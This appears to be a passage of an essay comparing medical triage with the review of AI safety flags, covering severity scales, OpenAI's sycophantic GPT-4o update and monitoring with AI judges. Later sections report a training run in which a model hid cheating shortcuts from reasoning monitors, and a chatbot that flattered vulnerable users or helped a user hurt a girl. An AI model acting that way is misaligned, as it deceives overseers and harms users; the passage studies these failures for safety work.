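Ending a surge takes as much care as starting one, as OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on 7 July showed. Anthropic set strict exit criteria for each team in its April drive, and most teams had met them by early summer. After the July incidents, it restarted its tests and training in stages, and some high-risk training environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand. A surge in safety review might end once engineers have fixed the cause and tried to reproduce the problem, the experts' backlog is below one day's work, and a sample of the closed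 flags has turned up nothing urgent.

Surge mode should also expire after a set time, perhaps a week, unless a senior manager renews it. Reviewers get tired, and the borrowed engineers have other jobs. If the manager has to keep renewing it for months, the workload is no longer a surge, and the developer should hire more reviewers or reduce the amount of work that needs review.

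## How harm from a model differs from bodily injury

START works on crush injuries, burns and gunshot wounds alike because most injuries that kill within hours do so by starving the brain of oxygen. As this happens, the casualty breathes badly, loses blood pressure or stops responding, and a responder can check for each of these signs without knowing the cause.

Even in medicine, how a patient feels doesn't always show how badly they are hurt. Someone who has absorbed a fatal dose of radiation may feel well for days after the first bout of sickness, so doctors sort radiation casualties by other signs, such as how soon they began to vomit. Safety flags always pose this difficulty, because a suicidal message, a stolen database and a request for help with a weapon lead to harm by different routes, and no short list of signs covers all three.

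### No common scale

A paramedic compares patients' chances of survival, but a reviewer may have to choose among cases as different as a user who hints at suicide, an agent that has posted 100,000 customers' addresses on a public website, and a user who has received partial help with a poison.

Researchers have built severity scales for AI incidents, but most rank each kind of harm separately. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A financial loss and a physical injury can both be at level 4, but that doesn't make them equally bad. Mylius, who described an earlier version with ten categories, explicitly declined to claim that the levels were equivalent across categories.

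A scale that puts different harms side by side implies an exchange rate between them, and these rates vary widely. An expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. If those are equally bad, one death is equivalent to $100,000 in losses. California's SB 53 puts death or serious injury to more than 50 people alongside more than $1 billion in property damage, which works out at $20 million per casualty, or 200 times as much. Neither the researchers nor the legislators were trying to put a dollar value on a life, but American regulators have to, and they generally use a figure above $10 million.

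The dollar value assigned to a death can reverse the order of a review queue. Suppose one flag is a data leak that will cost an extra $50,000 if it waits, and another carries a 1% chance of a death that prompt review would prevent. If a death is valued at $100,000, prompt review of the second flag is worth $1,000, so the leak goes first. If a death is valued at $20 million, it is worth $200,000, so the second flag goes first.

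Gomez and colleagues call this "implicit commensuration" and acknowledge that their own escalation criteria involve it. They warn that thresholds suit harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, better than diffuse ones. In their test, the sexualised images and the psychological harm each reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to add up those ratings. MIT's tracker now has a category for psychological harm, so such cases get a score, but nobody has settled how that score compares with a financial loss.

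The same words can also do more harm to one person than to another. A chatbot that agrees with a strange theory may amuse most users but badly harm someone with psychosis. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but don't use either to adjust an incident's severity rating. A first-pass sort could easily make this adjustment, for instance by raising a yellow flag to red if the user is probably a child.

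A developer can avoid many of these comparisons. Mental health and security specialists can't do each other's work, so flags about suicide and flags about break-ins can wait in separate queues without being ranked against each other. Managers still have to compare the two when they decide how many specialists of each kind to hire, but they can take weeks over that and argue about it openly. SSVC, the system for software flaws, also does without a universal ranking. It rates a flaw by the risk to a particular organisation. CERT/CC explains that a supplier may therefore have little reason to worry about a flaw that another company urgently wants fixed.

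### One fault behind many flags

Splinting one patient's broken thigh does nothing for another patient who is breathing too fast. But copies of a model share the same weights and often the same instructions, so one fault can produce thousands of flags and one repair can stop them.

Looking for a common cause is worthwhile even when the chance of finding one is small. Reviewing 200 similar flags a day takes 133 hours at 40 minutes each. If an expert spends a day looking for a shared fault and has a one-in-ten chance of finding and fixing it, the search saves an average of 13 hours of review for every day the fault would have lasted.

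Banks already have to group incidents in this way. Gomez and colleagues cite DORA, the European Union's law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems, which requires firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. They found no working equivalent in the AI Act or SB 53. In their criteria, they distinguish between technical causes, a model's capabilities and the surrounding context, and use a different time window for each when grouping incidents. A bug might produce all its flags within a day, while a political campaign could produce them for months.

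Repairing a model doesn't help the people it has already harmed. When a manufacturer recalls a contaminated medicine, doctors still have to treat the patients who took it. A developer that withdraws a faulty model should search for the users the model harmed, and those cases need individual review.

Withdrawing a model can also do harm. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend, according to Khaleej Times. The users most attached to a model may be the ones it was harming, and a sudden change could distress them. This risk is a reason to have crisis staff ready on the day a model is withdrawn, but it does little to justify leaving a dangerous model running.

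### Harm that no single conversation shows

In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI suspects that the update made the model sycophantic because it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

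OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

A better triage team would probably not have caught the model's flattery sooner, because it could look harmless in a single exchange. Khaleej Times gives the example of a user who jokingly pitched a cafe for soggy cereal and got an encouraging reply. A first-pass reviewer would have correctly given that exchange a green tag. The flattery was dangerous because it reached hundreds of millions of people, some of whom were losing touch with reality.

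Restoring an earlier version of the model did not fully remove the shared cause of harm either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. The company kept that version to preserve improvements in mathematics, science and coding. New York Times reporters, rather than OpenAI, compiled a list of nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in an investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused each crisis, and an update that lasted a few days can't explain all of them.

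The first warnings came from people who noticed something odd. In March, users sent Altman puzzling emails saying a chatbot understood them as nobody ever had, and in April expert testers had doubts. A doctor who sees three strange cases in a week can sometimes spot an epidemic before it shows up in the statistics. Safety reviewers should likewise be able to report a pattern even when every flag in it is green.

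OpenAI has since built several ways to find such patterns. In May 2025 it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the only evidence is testers' judgment. It later began to search conversations for suicide and self-harm. It also uses AI judges, reasoning models that read old conversations and look for problems nobody has named in advance. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how they work:

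1. A judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. It considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. It rates the severity of any problem from 0 to 7.
4. Models group the problems found across millions of conversations into common themes.

One judge noticed that ChatGPT had ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue. A single offer is harmless, but by the eighth the user was annoyed. The judges also identified known differences between GPT-4o and its successors without knowing what to expect. This is encouraging, but it shows only that they can find problems people had already found by other means.

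The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its behaviour in conversations where the mood worsened as in other conversations. A worsening mood is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to check first, but it is weak evidence of a violation on its own. If the model broke the rules in 2% of other conversations, it would break them in about 4% of those where the mood worsened, and the remaining 96% would be false alarms.

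A user's mood is a particularly poor sign of sycophancy, because it may not worsen until long after the flattery began to do harm. Heavy use may be a better sign. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may talk to chatbots more, but either way their conversations deserve closer review.

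To detect a gradual change, a developer has to measure rates, and rare harms require very large samples. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.10%, it would need to check about 150,000 users before the rise and another 150,000 after it. Human reviewers would need 50,000 hours to do this at ten minutes per user, so AI has to do most of the reading.

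Developers would also need to agree on what to count. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations. It found potential for severe "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment overlaps with OpenAI's signs of psychosis or mania but isn't the same thing, so comparing the two figures wouldn't show which company's users are worse off.

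An alarm that responds to changes needs a healthy baseline. If OpenAI had taken its baseline from early April 2025, when the flattering March version was already in use, the alarm would have stopped as soon as OpenAI restored that version. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed steps, each developer will set its own baseline.

Reviewing reports of harm from AI models has more in common with tracking epidemics than with triage. According to TIME, Mylius is helping to develop a framework that uses disease surveillance techniques to interpret reports of AI incidents. When public health officials find an outbreak, they tell hospitals which symptoms to look for. Similarly, a developer that sees one kind of harm becoming more common could change what its first-pass reviewers check.

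### The injured person is somewhere else

A reviewer often has to protect someone who is only mentioned in the transcript. Sheahan describes a user who wanted to make a girl cry. ChatGPT helped with increasingly harsh tactics, and the AI judge flagged the conversation because the user was growing anxious, although the girl needed the protection. Another user asked ChatGPT to polish messages begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judge flagged that conversation because the messages made their sender sound distressed, and it might have missed a calmer scammer.

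Normal breathing is a reassuring sign in a casualty, but a reviewer can infer very little about the intended victim from a calm tone in a transcript. The first-pass sort's questions about what an activity can reach and whether it could seriously harm anyone are more useful here than any question about the user's state of mind.

Emergency call handlers already prioritise patients they can't see by asking the caller, often a passer-by, a fixed set of questions about breathing and consciousness. Similarly, a chatbot can ask users whether they are safe, and a security specialist can check whether a stolen file has appeared online. But the girl and the target of the scam don't know that anybody is discussing them, so the reviewer can protect them only by acting on the user's account.

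Some victims are even further away. Gomez and colleagues examined a group of propaganda campaigns, funded by Russian military intelligence, that used AI to mass-produce fake news. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the connection between the campaigns. The researchers concluded that the pattern would not have shown up even if every AI developer had shared its data. Developers can see how people use their models, but only outsiders see the resulting damage, and they can't see the use that led to it.

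The person who can stop the harm may also be elsewhere. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied more than 200 incidents and found six ways in which AI leads to harm. In three, people deliberately design a system to do harm, misuse a harmless one or attack one. The other three are AI errors, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", in which a system does damage simply because of where an organisation chose to use it. A developer's reviewer can ban someone who misuses a chatbot. But if an insurance company has built its customer service on the developer's model and given it an unsuitable job, only the insurer can change that job, so the reviewer needs to know whom to contact there.

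### Signs that can be disguised

Some signs of a model's misbehaviour can disappear once developers use them in training, whereas a casualty's breathing rate doesn't change when responders count it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run in which the training process put pressure on the written reasoning as well as on the results. During the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions had 26% more features associated with cheating. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

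If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned in its written reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A reviewer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have wrongly reported a modest improvement.

The run was small and did not produce a model for public use, so the figures don't show how often Google's released models hide shortcuts. The explanation is still fairly convincing, because mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a second run where the training process had no access to the reasoning.

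Developers can avoid this mistake by leaving the reasoning out of training, as OpenAI has tried to do. But in *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company's ability to rely on reading models' reasoning is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they can do more without writing any reasoning at all. The UK's AI Security Institute has found a similar decline in many of the properties that make models easy to monitor, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

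Written reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes reading it as potentially far more effective than watching only what a model does and says. Pachocki hopes to combine this with monitors that read a model's internal calculations. For a first-pass sort, it is sensible to let suspicious reasoning raise a flag's category but never to let innocent-looking reasoning lower it. A reviewer who wants to downgrade a flag should look for evidence the agent can't write, such as a log, kept on a separate machine, of the files it opened.

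Users can also disguise signs of harm. Someone who learns that reviewers dismiss violent fiction may describe a real plan as a novel. Hospital patients sometimes exaggerate their pain to be seen sooner, but few try to look healthier than they are to a paramedic who could save them. Safety review is closer in this respect to airport security, where staff assume that some people are trying to get past them and vary their checks.

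### Outcomes that nobody records

Hospitals record who dies, but a developer often can't find out what happened after a flag, whether or not it called the police. If a reviewer pauses an agent and nothing bad happens, the pause may have prevented a disaster or interrupted harmless work.

Developers and researchers therefore tend to test their tools against expert opinion. OpenAI compared its judges' severity ratings with human experts' labels and found that newer models agreed more closely with the experts. MIT tested its incident classifier the same way. These tests can show that a model can replace an expert's first reading, but not that the experts are right about who is in danger. Most of the simulated tests of START had the same problem.

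Public records of AI incidents give an incomplete picture of the harm models cause. The AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, but Hoffmann notes that it depends on journalists and so over-represents cases that attract attention. A developer that designed its questions around the database would get better at finding newsworthy harms. Other harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, rarely appear as separate incidents.

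Even good outcome data can go out of date when the model changes. Suppose a developer learns the outcome of one urgent flag a day, and its triage catches 80% of urgent flags. It would need about 250 cases, or eight months of data, to measure that rate to within five percentage points. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so a model like it would have changed about three times in those eight months. Human physiology has not changed since 1983, so a 2001 study of START is still informative today.

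Better evidence is possible for some flags. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as injury or property damage, from intangible harm, such as bias or loss of privacy. It finds that data on tangible harm are more consistent. It also separates harm that happened from harm that might have happened. A developer could test the sort on its own agents first, because its logs show whether an agent deleted a file or got into another system, and treat the results for conversations as much less certain.

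A developer could also use its existing review delays to get its first real measure of how much harm an hour's delay causes. When several flags are in the same category, software could choose the next one at random. The developer could then compare flags that waited ten minutes with flags that waited six hours and see, for example, how often the agents went on to break a rule. The average wait would be no longer than the shortage of reviewers already requires. Flags that might involve a risk to someone's life should be excluded from the experiment.

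### What carries over

Although transcripts differ from bodies, developers still need a quick first sort because they have too few reviewers. START's rule that responders move on without a diagnosis also applies. A reviewer who sees an agent spreading instructions to other agents can pause it without knowing why it is spreading them.

Triage fits best when a flag concerns one person or one running agent, harm could follow within hours, and a reviewer can intervene. The user with the bottle of pills is such a case. The agent trying to get into a locked folder is another, provided the reviewer checks the logs rather than the agent's explanation.

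For other flags, a first-pass reviewer could add a second mark beside the colour. An engineer would get a copy of any flag marked "possibly one of many" and look for a shared fault. The analysts who track rates would get a copy of any flag marked "odd, but harmless alone". Neither mark would change the flag's place in the queue, so a user in immediate danger would not have to wait while somebody investigates the model.
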